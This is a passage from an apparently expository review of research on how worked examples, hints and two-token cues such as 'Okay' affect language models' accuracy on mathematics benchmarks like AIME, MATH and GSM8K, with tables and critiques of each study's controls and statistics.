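The fall with three examples may partly reflect a lack of space. The AIME examples averaged about 6,900 tokens each, so three filled more than 20,000. Wang and colleagues list a maximum context of 32,000 tokens. If that limit applied to this experiment and covered both the prompt and the response, as context limits usually do, the model had about 12,000 tokens left to solve an AIME problem, compared with nearly 32,000 without examples. The GPQA chains of thought were half as long, which is consistent with the smaller losses there, although the science questions may also have been less sensitive for other reasons. A single AIME example left about 25,000 tokens,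 so the losses with one example are better evidence that the content itself lowered accuracy.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Process In-Context Learning*, also found that a single example tends to lower accuracy, though by less. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, average accuracy on four mathematics test sets was 77.7% without an example and between 72.0% and 77.6% with one, depending on which of eight methods was used to choose it. For a similar model based on Llama, seven of the eight methods gave lower accuracy than using no example, and one gave slightly higher accuracy. Accuracy was lower with four examples than with one.

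R1's solutions made little difference to the instruction-tuned models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, yet they lowered the scores of reasoning models. The tests differed in difficulty, which may be part of the reason. Another possibility is that a reasoning model already has an effective way of working through a problem, and an example can pull it away from that.

### Two explanations for the harm

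Wang and colleagues split the process into two stages. Let x be the problem, D the examples, z the model's chain of thought and y its answer. Then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D).

The examples can lower accuracy by making the model's reasoning worse or by leading it to a wrong answer after adequate reasoning. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let a model reason with the example in its prompt, then removed the example and had the model answer from the problem and its reasoning alone. This recovered some of the lost accuracy but did not reach the zero-shot level, so at least some of the harm must have occurred during the reasoning.

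Wang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the model mistakes the problem for the similar one in the example and copies steps from it. In their illustration, the example uses the digits 1 to 8 to form two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test problem also uses the digits 1 to 8, but it concerns eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model states that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18. They call this an inappropriate copy that ignores the conditions for divisibility.

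However, the statement that Wang and colleagues single out is true, so the solution's error lies elsewhere. A number is divisible by 11 when the sum of its digits in odd positions and the sum of its digits in even positions differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference must be even, and it can't exceed 16, because the four largest digits add up to 26 and the four smallest to 10. The only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so both sums must be 18. The model may well have copied this number from the example without deriving it. It also needed to require an even last digit. Leaving that out would double the count, since exactly half of the 4,608 arrangements with equal sums are even.

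The second proposed cause is that the model fails to extract a useful strategy from the example and apply it. Here the example handles a rule about neighbours by listing every adjacent pair, A–B, B–C and so on, and marking which are forbidden. The test problem has 16 chairs in a row and requires that nobody sit between two other people. Listing the adjacent chairs would have shown that the rule forbids three occupied chairs in a row. The model skipped the list and wrongly assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. With eight people, that assumption allows only 9 ways to choose the chairs, instead of 2,907.

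This case could equally illustrate the first cause, since the example's rule was about pairs and the model may have copied it. Wang and colleagues do not report how often either error occurs, or whether the models avoided these errors without the example. Both causes are plausible, but a few selected solutions can't show how much of the loss each explains.

### Extracting an insight from the example

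If copying is the problem, the model should learn from the example without having it at hand while it solves the test problem. Wang and colleagues' method, Insight-to-Solve, does this in three steps:

1. The model compares the two problems and notes where they differ.
2. It reads the example's solution and writes down the strategies that should carry over.
3. It solves the test problem with these notes. The prompt no longer contains the example's solution, although the template still includes its question.

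An optional extension has the model look for errors in its reasoning and revise it, up to three times.

On AIME 2025, the method raised GPT-4.1's average accuracy over five runs from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four more of the 30 problems. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. GPT-4.1 is an instruction-tuned model that wasn't trained to reason at length, so it may have benefited from working on the problem in several passes, regardless of what the example contained.

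Wang and colleagues compared the method with majority voting on three open reasoning models. Insight-to-Solve uses the test problem in three separate prompts, so they compared it with a vote among three answers. For the version with revision, they used a vote among 32 answers, which they consider roughly comparable.

| Model | Zero-shot | Insight-to-Solve | Vote among 3 | With revision | Vote among 32 |
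|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

The insights scored 1 to 3 points higher than a vote among three attempts, a difference of less than one problem. The longer procedure scored lower than a vote among 32 attempts for every model. The method turns an example that lowers accuracy relative to zero-shot into one that raises it, but on AIME it has little or no advantage over spending the same effort on more attempts.

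A fairer test of the insights would run the same three steps with an unrelated example. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would come from the extra passes. For comparison, in the research on concepts proposed by a model, irrelevant concepts produced only a small part of the improvement.

### An example in the middle of the reasoning

Process In-Context Learning, a method from Gao and colleagues, supplies a worked example only after the model has started on the problem. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "maybe", the system pauses it and asks whether it is confused about something specific. If so, the model summarizes the difficulty. The system then searches for a solved problem that fits both the question and the summary, inserts it into the reasoning and lets the model continue.

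In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises the house's value by 150%. Without help, the model applied the 150% to the total cost of $130,000 and calculated a profit of $65,000. The increase applies to the purchase price, so the house gains $120,000 and is worth $200,000, for a profit of $70,000. With the new method, the model stopped after adding up the costs, received an example and got the right answer.

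With at most one insertion per problem, the method raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 77.7% to 83.0%. That average gives each test set equal weight, although two of the sets are very small. Accuracy rose by 10 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and by 7.5 points on 40 problems from another competition, or three more correct answers on each. Those six answers account for about four fifths of the rise in the average. The gain was 2.2 points on 500 MATH problems and 1.6 points on GSM8K. The AIME scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which is consistent with a single run, so much of the gain there could be due to chance.

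Two controls at least gave results in the expected direction. When the system inserted a random example at the moment of confusion, the 7B model scored 87.8% on MATH, compared with 88.0% zero-shot and 90.2% with the full method, so the pause and the summary did not help by themselves. When the system inserted a relevant example at every hesitation without checking for confusion, the model scored 89.0%. Three or four interruptions per problem were worse than one or two. Gao and colleagues suggest that frequent interruptions break up the model's reasoning.

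### Base models in 2026

Cheng and colleagues left base models out of their experiments because the models often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions. Examples still matter for base models. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, describes reasoning scores as particularly sensitive to the examples in the prompt, whose quality and length could both change the results substantially. On 500 MATH problems, examples with longer reasoning generally raised accuracy, although individual models responded differently.

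A set of examples that suits one base model may handicap another, which makes it hard to compare them fairly. Yandex looked for examples that worked well across several models. With five such examples, all containing extended reasoning, its own model scored 91.1% on the 500 MATH problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 80.7%.

On harder tests, including AIME 2026, Yandex used no examples, because they can limit how long a model reasons. It gave each model many attempts, since base models often make formatting errors and their results vary widely between attempts. Yandex's own model and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base both reached a pass@32 of 96.7% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base stayed close to zero on these tests in every setting Yandex tried. Its MATH score suggests it could do a good deal of mathematics, but it may have needed examples to get started.

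LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is the one reasoning test for which Yandex reports single-attempt scores both with and without an example:

| Base model | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models' scores are indistinguishable with an example but up to 26 points apart without one. The temperature was also 0 with the example and 1 without, so the example may not explain the whole change. But the same switch in setup raised one model's score by 10 points and lowered another's by 16, so no single rule about examples fits all base models.

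Differences in pretraining probably explain much of this. Yandex ended its model's pretraining with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agentic data, so the model had already been trained on many long chains of thought before instruction tuning. It can produce one without an example, and an example with shorter reasoning may lead it to stop too soon.

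## Which parts of a worked example the model uses

A worked example shows a model a layout for the answer, the practice of writing out steps, a method and a correct result. Researchers separate the effects of these parts by changing one, such as by replacing valid steps with nonsense, and checking whether the example still improves accuracy.

Judging whether a gain survives takes two baselines, the accuracy without examples and the accuracy with intact ones. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports both for this reason. The share of the gain that survives is

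(altered − none) / (intact − none).

Suppose a model scores 20% without examples, 50% with intact ones and 40% with altered ones. The altered examples preserve 80% of the accuracy but only two thirds of the gain. If intact examples don't raise accuracy, the fraction of the gain preserved is meaningless.

Changing only one property of an example is also hard. In related experiments, researchers corrupt one part of a chain of thought to see which part matters most. The end may seem to matter most only because the last sentence states the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) checks for this by deleting the "The answer is" sentence, including its number, from GSM8K solutions and leaving the other steps unchanged.

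### Wrong labels and invalid steps

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran an influential early experiment of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, though not on mathematics. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, with 16 labelled examples in each prompt. When they replaced the labels with random ones, scores usually fell by less than 5 points and stayed well above the scores without examples.

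With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the researchers also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of the four cases they describe, the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no examples. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere typically lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing what sort of text to expect and which answers were available.

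That explanation doesn't carry over directly to mathematics, where the answer seldom comes from a short list. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, therefore altered the reasoning in worked examples for GSM8K. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version runs as follows:

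1. The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah.
2. After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they have 45 − 6 = 39 left.

The 6 comes from nowhere, and the steps don't justify the answer, but the answer is still correct. In other versions the researchers started from the valid solutions and either shuffled the order of their parts or replaced them with material from outside the problem. They tested text-davinci-002 on 800 problems:

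| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Numbers shuffled | 35.8% |
| Wording shuffled | 25.8% |
| Numbers and wording shuffled | 23.1% |
| Numbers replaced with random ones | 27.5% |
| Wording replaced with another solution's | 32.8% |
| Numbers and wording replaced | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that invalid reasoning preserves over 80% of the performance. By the formula above, it preserves 73% of the gain over answers alone. The loss of 9 points is too large to be chance. On 196 problems, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer, and on 134 of these it was the prompt with valid examples, a difference of about five standard errors.

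Kojima and colleagues' results may explain the 73%. The same model scored 40.7% on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, about the same as with invalid examples. Invalid examples may therefore do little more than get the model to write out steps, with valid reasoning in the examples adding another 9 points. When the model reached the right answer after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound, so it had not copied the bad logic.

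The last row of the table shows that the examples still affected the model. When the example solutions were unrelated to their questions, accuracy fell below the level for examples that gave only answers. The model's own solutions then contained only 10% of the intermediate numbers they needed, compared with 44% after valid examples. The model had probably copied the pattern of following a question with an unrelated solution.

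Wei and colleagues found that examples with the reasoning after the answer did no better than examples without reasoning. Reminding the model of relevant knowledge was therefore not enough, and it had to write its steps before answering. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) found that lengthening the reasoning in examples raised accuracy even when the extra steps added no knowledge or the reasoning contained misleading information. Shortening it lowered accuracy even when the key information remained. Outside mathematics, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found that illogical examples worked nearly as well as valid ones on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

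### Masked and scrambled examples

By 2025, worked examples had stopped helping many instruction-tuned models, which changes how to interpret tests of which parts of an example a model uses. In Cheng and colleagues' masking test, part of the apparent benefit came from the closing phrase "So the answer is", which suited a flawed grading script.

Masking only the questions also lowered accuracy, and masking the solutions too lowered it further. These losses are harder to interpret because masking the solutions could have removed mathematical guidance or made the model less likely to imitate the closing phrase. Repeating the masking with a corrected script would distinguish between these explanations.

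The researchers also damaged the solutions in three kinds of examples: the standard ones, solutions by Qwen2.5-Max and long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most cases the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters lost little accuracy. The 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens masked than with the solutions intact.

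Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore examples, and add that Qwen2.5-7B gave them little attention (the weight a model places on earlier tokens when it produces the next one). But even intact examples had improved these models' accuracy little or not at all over zero-shot prompting, so there was hardly any benefit to lose when the examples were damaged. The sample prompts also leave the questions readable and repeat the instruction to reason step by step after each one. The noise test would reveal most about the older models that did gain from examples, such as Llama 2 7B, but it did not include them.

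The examples do affect the models' answers, so "ignore" is also too strong. Most sets of examples lowered the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy on MATH. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang and colleagues found that a single R1 solution also reduced reasoning models' accuracy on AIME 2025.

### Relevant or merely correct

A relevant example might still be better than an unrelated one. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, tested this with examples that the model wrote for itself. Earlier researchers had reported gains from asking a model to recall related problems, solve them and then solve the problem in question. Qin and colleagues changed the request so that GPT-3.5 would produce unrelated problems instead. They used three samples of 500 problems from each test set:

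| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 71.5% | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| Problems "not applicable" to this one | 75.5% | 36.1% | 55.8% |
| Random mathematics problems | 75.1% | 36.3% | 55.7% |
| Random problems from other subjects | 76.3% | 34.1% | 55.2% |
| Random biology problems | 75.3% | 34.6% | 54.9% |

GPT-3.5 was more accurate with an example about photosynthesis than with a related mathematics problem. It had followed the instructions, since the relevant examples scored much closer in meaning to the test problems. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B also did worst with relevant examples on GSM8K. However, the experiment had no zero-shot condition, so the biology examples may not have helped at all, and the relevant ones may have lowered accuracy.

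The relevant problems were harder, and GPT-3.5 often got them wrong. For a question about addition in base 7, its relevant problem had two three-digit numbers in an unknown base that add up to 777, where reversing the digits of one changes the sum to 888. Its "not applicable" problem was to solve 2x + 5 = 10. Qin and colleagues checked 50 MATH examples of each kind and found that 62% of the relevant ones were correct, compared with 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems.

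They then moved the examples from GPT-3.5's output into a new prompt, before the test problem. In one version they replaced the examples' answers with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct, and in another with random numbers.

| Test set and answers in the examples | Relevant | "Not applicable" | Random mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5's own | 71.2% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4's | 75.2% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
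| GSM8K, random numbers | 70.0% | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| MATH, GPT-3.5's own | 37.0% | 39.8% | 39.2% |
| MATH, GPT-4's | 44.4% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| MATH, random numbers | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.8% |

When the examples had accurate answers, relevant ones went from worst to best on MATH. Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters and relevance does not, but these results suggest that relevance helps on harder problems once the examples are correct. The evidence is modest, because the scores appear to come from a single run on 500 problems, which makes the lead of 3 to 4 points only 1.4 to 2 standard errors. On GSM8K, which requires only elementary methods, all three kinds of examples worked equally well after correction.

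The correctness of the examples doesn't fully explain the results either. Correcting the relevant MATH examples, of which about 38% were wrong, raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while making all their answers wrong lowered it by only 1 point. If only the share of correct answers mattered, the second change should have had the larger effect. Perhaps GPT-4's answers included better working that GPT-3.5 could use on the related test problem. That would also explain why correcting unrelated examples added only about 1 point.

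A method that needed less computation worked about as well as most of the others. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a few random problems once, checked them by hand and used the same ones for every test problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was slightly higher with fixed biology examples (77.9%) than with fixed mathematics examples (75.7%), but on MATH it was lower (34.9% against 36.8%).

### Creating an example and reading one

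In Qin and colleagues' first experiment, the model wrote each example just before solving the test problem. Any benefit could have come from writing the example or from having it to consult. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, separated the two by comparing zero-shot prompting with two other conditions:

- **Integrated:** the model creates a similar problem, answers it and then answers the test problem, all in one response.
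- **Decoupled:** the model creates and answers a similar problem in one conversation, and receives it as a ready-made example in a new one.

For instance, the test problem is to count the ways to put five distinguishable balls into three distinguishable boxes, which is 3⁵ = 243. The model makes up a version with four balls and two boxes and gives the answer 2⁴ = 16. It must write only the final answers, without a solution to either problem.

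| Model | GSM8K: zero-shot | Integrated | Decoupled | MATH: zero-shot | Integrated | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 57.9% | 49.1% | 33.3% | 39.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 54.6% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 34.4% | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 25.3% | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1% | 16.5% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 9.9% |

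Creating an example raised the model's accuracy by about 5 points on average, while reading one raised it by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH. The integrated prompt did better in all ten comparisons, so its advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The ban on written solutions probably explains much of the gain. Under this ban, GPT-4.1 scores below 60% on grade-school problems, whereas the older GPT-4 exceeded 90% when it could show its work. A model that must answer at once can't write out intermediate steps, but writing a similar problem gives it room for some. When Gwak and colleagues allowed chain-of-thought on MATH, the integrated prompt beat zero-shot by only 1.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They say the test had 5,000 problems, but the percentages fit about 487, which would make these leads six and four problems. Neither lead is distinguishable from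 chance. GPT-4o-mini did worst when it read a ready-made example (72.9%, against 75.4% zero-shot).

Other controls show that the title overstates the case for creation:

- Gwak and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the ready-made example before answering. Its MATH score rose from 32.6% to 35.9%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to the integrated prompt. For Gemini, copying closed about 70% of the gap. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing the example, whether or not the model has to invent it.
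- When GPT-4o read the very examples it had created under the integrated prompt, it scored 33.7% on MATH, so better examples explain only a small part of the gap.
- Llama 3.3 70B scored 33.8% on GSM8K after producing 50 random characters in place of an example. That is 1 point above zero-shot, too little to tell whether meaningless text helps.

The largest gain came when Gwak and colleagues changed the example's content by having Llama 3.3 70B explain why it had created each problem. Its GSM8K score rose from 35.2% to 45.5% under the integrated prompt, and from 33.6% to 41.6% when it received the example ready-made. The model therefore did better when it read an example with an explanation (41.6%) than when it created one without (35.2%). The explanation could easily work as a hint, since the model had designed the problem to help with the test problem.

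### Two tokens in place of an example

If examples work mainly by getting a model to reason, a shorter prompt might have the same effect. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with a paragraph break, and the second was "Okay". On 500 MATH problems, this opening raised pass@1 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

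The method finds these openings, called token cues, without using any correct answers. It lists the 20 openings the model is most likely to produce and, with each one, samples 16 responses to each of 30 training problems. It then picks the opening after which the final answers agree most often.

An arbitrary opening did not have this effect. In a test of ten openings containing random tokens, Olmo-3-7B scored between 27% and 47%, compared with 41.5% without a cue. All ten made the responses longer, so length alone does not explain the gain. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70%, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth gave 23–30%, below the score without it.

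The cue mostly made Olmo use an ability it already had, since its pass@16 on the 500 MATH problems was 94.0% without the cue and 95.4% with it. Reinforcement learning seems to have had a similar effect, because it raised the probability of this opening from 14% to 65%. Results varied more on harder problems. Qwen3-14B's pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 38% to 62%, so its cue helped it solve problems that it often failed to solve in 16 attempts without the cue.

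Wang and colleagues also placed cues after four fixed worked examples, which allows a direct comparison. The scores are pass@1 on the same 500 MATH problems. The zero-shot prompt here asks for a boxed answer and differs from the one used for Olmo-3-7B's 42% and 78%. The cue varies with the model and prompt.

| Base model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with cue | Four examples | Four examples with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
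| Olmo-3-7B | 35.2% | 73.6% | 38.8% | 67.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 46.0% | 91.5% | 44.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% | 71.5% | 47.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 86.6% | 52.3% | 83.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20.9% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 38.2% |

All five models scored higher with a cue alone than with examples alone or with both. Without a cue, the examples lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 20 points. Their solutions are short, such as a few sentences to find where √(x−2)/√(5−x) is defined, and probably led the model to write short solutions too. SmolLM3-3B gained 17 points from the examples and nothing more from adding a cue, as one would expect if both triggered the same behaviour.

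Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. Without worked examples, it scored at most 2% with any of the cues tried, because most of its responses contained no answer that the grading script could find. Four worked examples raised its score to 18.7%, and adding cues to them lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Showing the model how to finish an answer evidently helped more than any of the cues.

Further training can make a cue redundant. Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode scored 96.8% both with and without a cue. That score left little room for improvement, but the result fits the idea that such models start reasoning unprompted.

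### How "chicken" became a cue

The word "Okay" has no mathematical content. Wang and colleagues suspected that it worked because of the text it appeared with in the training data. Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, included many reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of these traces began with "Okay".

To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mix of 10 billion tokens and repeated the mid-training from the same starting point, with everything else unchanged. Without the edit, opening a response with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on the MATH problems. After the edit, it gave 37.2%, almost the same as "Okay" in the same model (38.3%). Both scores are far below the released Olmo model's 78% because that model had ten times as much mid-training. "Okay" kept its effect even though the edit had removed it from the mid-training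 text, probably because the model had learned the association earlier in pretraining.

They did the same with an instruction in the prompt, replacing "step by step" in the training text with "duck duck goose". The retrained model scored 17% with "Think duck duck goose", up from 6%, and 15% with "Think step by step". Kojima and colleagues' sentence may therefore work partly because of the kind of text that surrounded such phrases in training, as well as because of its meaning.

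These edits are stronger evidence than a comparison of prompts, because the researchers created the association and then measured its effect. But the base models had been trained on many reasoning traces with similar openings, and the researchers note that cues may be unusually powerful in such models. The older models that gained from worked examples in 2022 may have depended less on a particular word.

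### Examples that contain something new

A two-token cue can't teach a theorem, so any method the model uses after reading one must come from training. The cue experiments therefore show that prompting a model to use what it already knows can improve accuracy by as much as worked examples were once credited with, but they leave open whether examples can do more than this. Most of the tests in which damaged or unrelated examples did well used grade-school arithmetic, where the model already knew every method it needed, so an example that taught a new method could hardly have improved its accuracy.

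*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) describes a case where the examples' content greatly affected accuracy. GPT-5.2 received ten worked examples, each with a formula and a full calculation, before a science problem. When the examples used the same formula as the test problem, it scored between 98.6% and 99.7% across five subjects. When they covered other tasks in the same subject, it scored between 62.2% and 85.6%. Both prompts demonstrated step-by-step reasoning, so a general trigger for such reasoning can't explain the gap of 14 to 37 points.

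However, part of this gap comes from the harm done by the mismatched examples, rather than from the help given by the matching ones. The mismatched examples showed the wrong procedure and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy below its zero-shot level, apparently by steering it away from formulas it could already use.

A cleaner test would use a rule that could not have been in the model's training data. Suppose a prompt shows that 2 ∘ 1 = 7 and 3 ∘ 2 = 15 without defining the made-up operation. A model might infer that a ∘ b means a² + 3b and calculate 4 ∘ 1 = 19. If the answers in the examples were random, the model could not infer the rule, whatever the opening word. Another test could apply the same kinds of damage to examples of a real but obscure theorem, using problems that the model fails without it. This would show how much of an example's value comes from its mathematics.

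## Hints written for one problem

A concept can be the right one for a problem and still give a model no idea how to begin. One CHAMP problem asks for all positive integers x and y such that x³ + 3 = 4y(y + 1). Mao and colleagues annotate it with a concept, the formula for factoring a sum or difference of two cubes, and with a hint, which is to express x³ as the product of two factors involving y. The hint leads to this solution:

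1. Moving the 3 across gives x³ = 4y² + 4y − 3 = (2y − 1)(2y + 3).
2. Both factors are odd and they differ by 4, so no number above 1 divides them both.
3. If two such numbers multiply to a cube, each of them must be a cube.
4. There would then be positive cubes a³ and b³ with a³ − b³ = 4. But a³ − b³ = (a − b)(a² + ab + b²), and the second bracket is at least 7, so the equation has no solutions.

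The concept is useful only in step 4. The original equation contains a single cube, so a model given only the formula has nothing to apply it to. The hint supplies step 1, and the remaining steps are fairly standard number theory.

The value of choosing an approach depends on what the model would have done otherwise. Suppose it tries approach i with probability qᵢ and carries that approach out correctly with probability eᵢ. Alone, it solves the problem with probability Σ qᵢeᵢ. If a hint makes it take approach h every time, it succeeds with probability eₕ, so the gain is

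eₕ − Σ qᵢeᵢ.

A hint can name the only approach that solves a problem. A model that tries this approach 20% of the time without the hint, and executes it correctly 60% of the time, then goes from 12% to 60% accuracy. A weaker model that tries it equally often but executes it correctly only 5% of the time goes from 1% to 5%. A strong model that already tries it 90% of the time and executes it correctly 95% of the time gains less than 10 percentage points. If other approaches also work, the hint lowers accuracy when the model is worse at the suggested approach than at the ones it would have tried.

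Some CHAMP hints only supply arithmetic rather than suggest an approach. One gives the factorization 264 = 6 × 44, which a solver needs to factor v² − 50v + 264 into (v − 6)(v − 44). Some of the gains on CHAMP may therefore come from making the calculations easier.

### Ten models on CHAMP

The table shows how hints changed the accuracy of the ten models Mao and colleagues tested, all from 2023 and 2024. The last column averages the change over six pairs of prompts, one without the concept and five that supply it in different ways.

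| Model | Problem alone | With hints | Change | Average change, six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 9.6% | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.9% | 15.6% | +3.7 | +3.0 |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 14.1% | 14.4% | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 18.1% | −2.6 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.1% | 23.7% | +2.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.5% | 31.9% | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 36.7% | 47.4% | +10.7 | +11.6 |
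| Llama 3 70B | 37.8% | 47.0% | +9.2 | +10.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 51.9% | +10.0 | +9.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1% | 62.2% | +4.1 | +8.5 |

Hints alone added 4.3 points on average, while none of the five ways of supplying a concept added more than 1.0. Llama 3 70B solved 25 more problems with hints, a gain of about three standard errors. Mistral 7B solved seven fewer, a drop of about one standard error, so hints may have made no difference to it.

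Over all six pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's gain is similar to GPT-4's. Its gain of 4.1 points here is small compared with those of the other strong models, but it is measured from a score of 58.1% on the problem alone, which may have been lucky.

CHAMP has no control with generic hints, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the hints' content and how much from having any hint at all. In Labiad and colleagues' experiments on harder problems, generic advice such as looking for symmetry added few points or none, so a 10-point gain from generic encouragement seems unlikely.

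### Background, definitions and method

Gui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ACADREASON*, compared three kinds of hint on questions drawn from research papers. The test has 50 questions, ten each in mathematics, computer science, economics, law and philosophy. Experts based each question on a theoretical paper published between 2023 and 2025, and wrote three sets of hints from the same paper:

- background, taken from the paper's introduction;
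- definitions of its main concepts;
- methodology, meaning the theoretical tools needed for the argument.

The hint writers were told to leave out conclusions and direct answers. GPT-5 mini graded each response in two ways. The pass rate is the share of responses that contained everything in the reference answer, and the checklist score is the share of required steps and facts that the tested model got right.

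| Hints in the prompt | GPT-5: pass rate | GPT-5: checklist | GPT-5: checklist, mathematics | Ten models: checklist, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 40.5% | 51.4% | 30.2% |
| Background | 16% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 34.6% |
| Definitions | 24% | 50.9% | 55.1% | 36.9% |
| Methodology | 34% | 64.3% | 70.1% | 50.0% |
| All three | 40% | 67.8% | – | – |

(The last column includes GPT-5 but leaves out Qwen3, whose published subject scores without hints duplicate those of Kimi K2.)

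When results are averaged over models, the order is the same for mathematics as for all five fields together. GPT-5 passed none of the ten mathematics questions when given the question alone or with background, one when given definitions, and four when given methodology. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of these effects, but methodology also gave every model its largest gain on the full checklist, 16 to 27 points.

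One explanation is that the models knew the general background, or could do without it, but did not know which method to use. Another is that the methodology hints contained more of the points that earned credit on the checklist. For a philosophy question about shared moral understanding, the methodology hint includes the aim of interpersonal justification, and answers earn credit on one checklist item for stating that aim. On philosophy questions, methodology hints raised GPT-5's checklist score from 56.6% to 90.6%. The experts may have followed the rule against direct answers more closely in mathematics, but Gui and colleagues do not report how often hints overlapped with the checklist.

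A model may also be able to find the method on its own. OAgents, which gives GPT-5 tools such as web search, passed 34% of the questions without hints, the same share as GPT-5 with methodology hints. It could have found a suitable method or the source paper online.

### How close the hint comes to the target

School examinations often split a hard problem into parts, with each part preparing for the next. In *H2R* (October 2026), Tu, Li and Wen used such problems to test whether a hint works better when it is closer to the final question. Their test set, HiMath, has 151 problems. Each defines an unfamiliar concept and then asks three questions of increasing difficulty, the third usually a proof.

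In one of them, the points (x, y) have whole-number coordinates from 1 to 8. A sequence of points is valid if each step changes one coordinate by 3 and the other by 4. The three questions are:

1. If the first point is (3, 3), what is the second?
2. Can (3, 2) and (4, 4) both appear in a valid sequence whose x-values alternate between the outer columns 1, 2, 7 and 8 and the inner columns 3, 4, 5 and 6?
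3. Prove that no valid sequence contains all 64 points.

Question 1 only shows how a step works, and the answer is (6, 7) or (7, 6). Question 2 requires the idea that x + y switches between odd and even, because each step changes it by 1 or 7. In an alternating sequence, all points in the inner columns are an even number of steps apart, so their sums are all odd or all even. The points (3, 2) and (4, 4) have sums of 5 and 8, so they can't both appear. This rules out alternating sequences in question 3. The solver still has to deal with sequences that step between the inner columns x = 3 and x = 6.

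Tu and colleagues tested eight models on the third question with different help. A correct solution to question 1 raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and a correct solution to question 2 raised it by 8.0. The gains varied between models, from 2.8 to 13.8 points for question 1 and from 0.7 to 17.4 for question 2. Tu and colleagues attribute the larger average gain to question 2 being closer to question 3. That is plausible, but they do not report whether the 2.5-point difference is significant.

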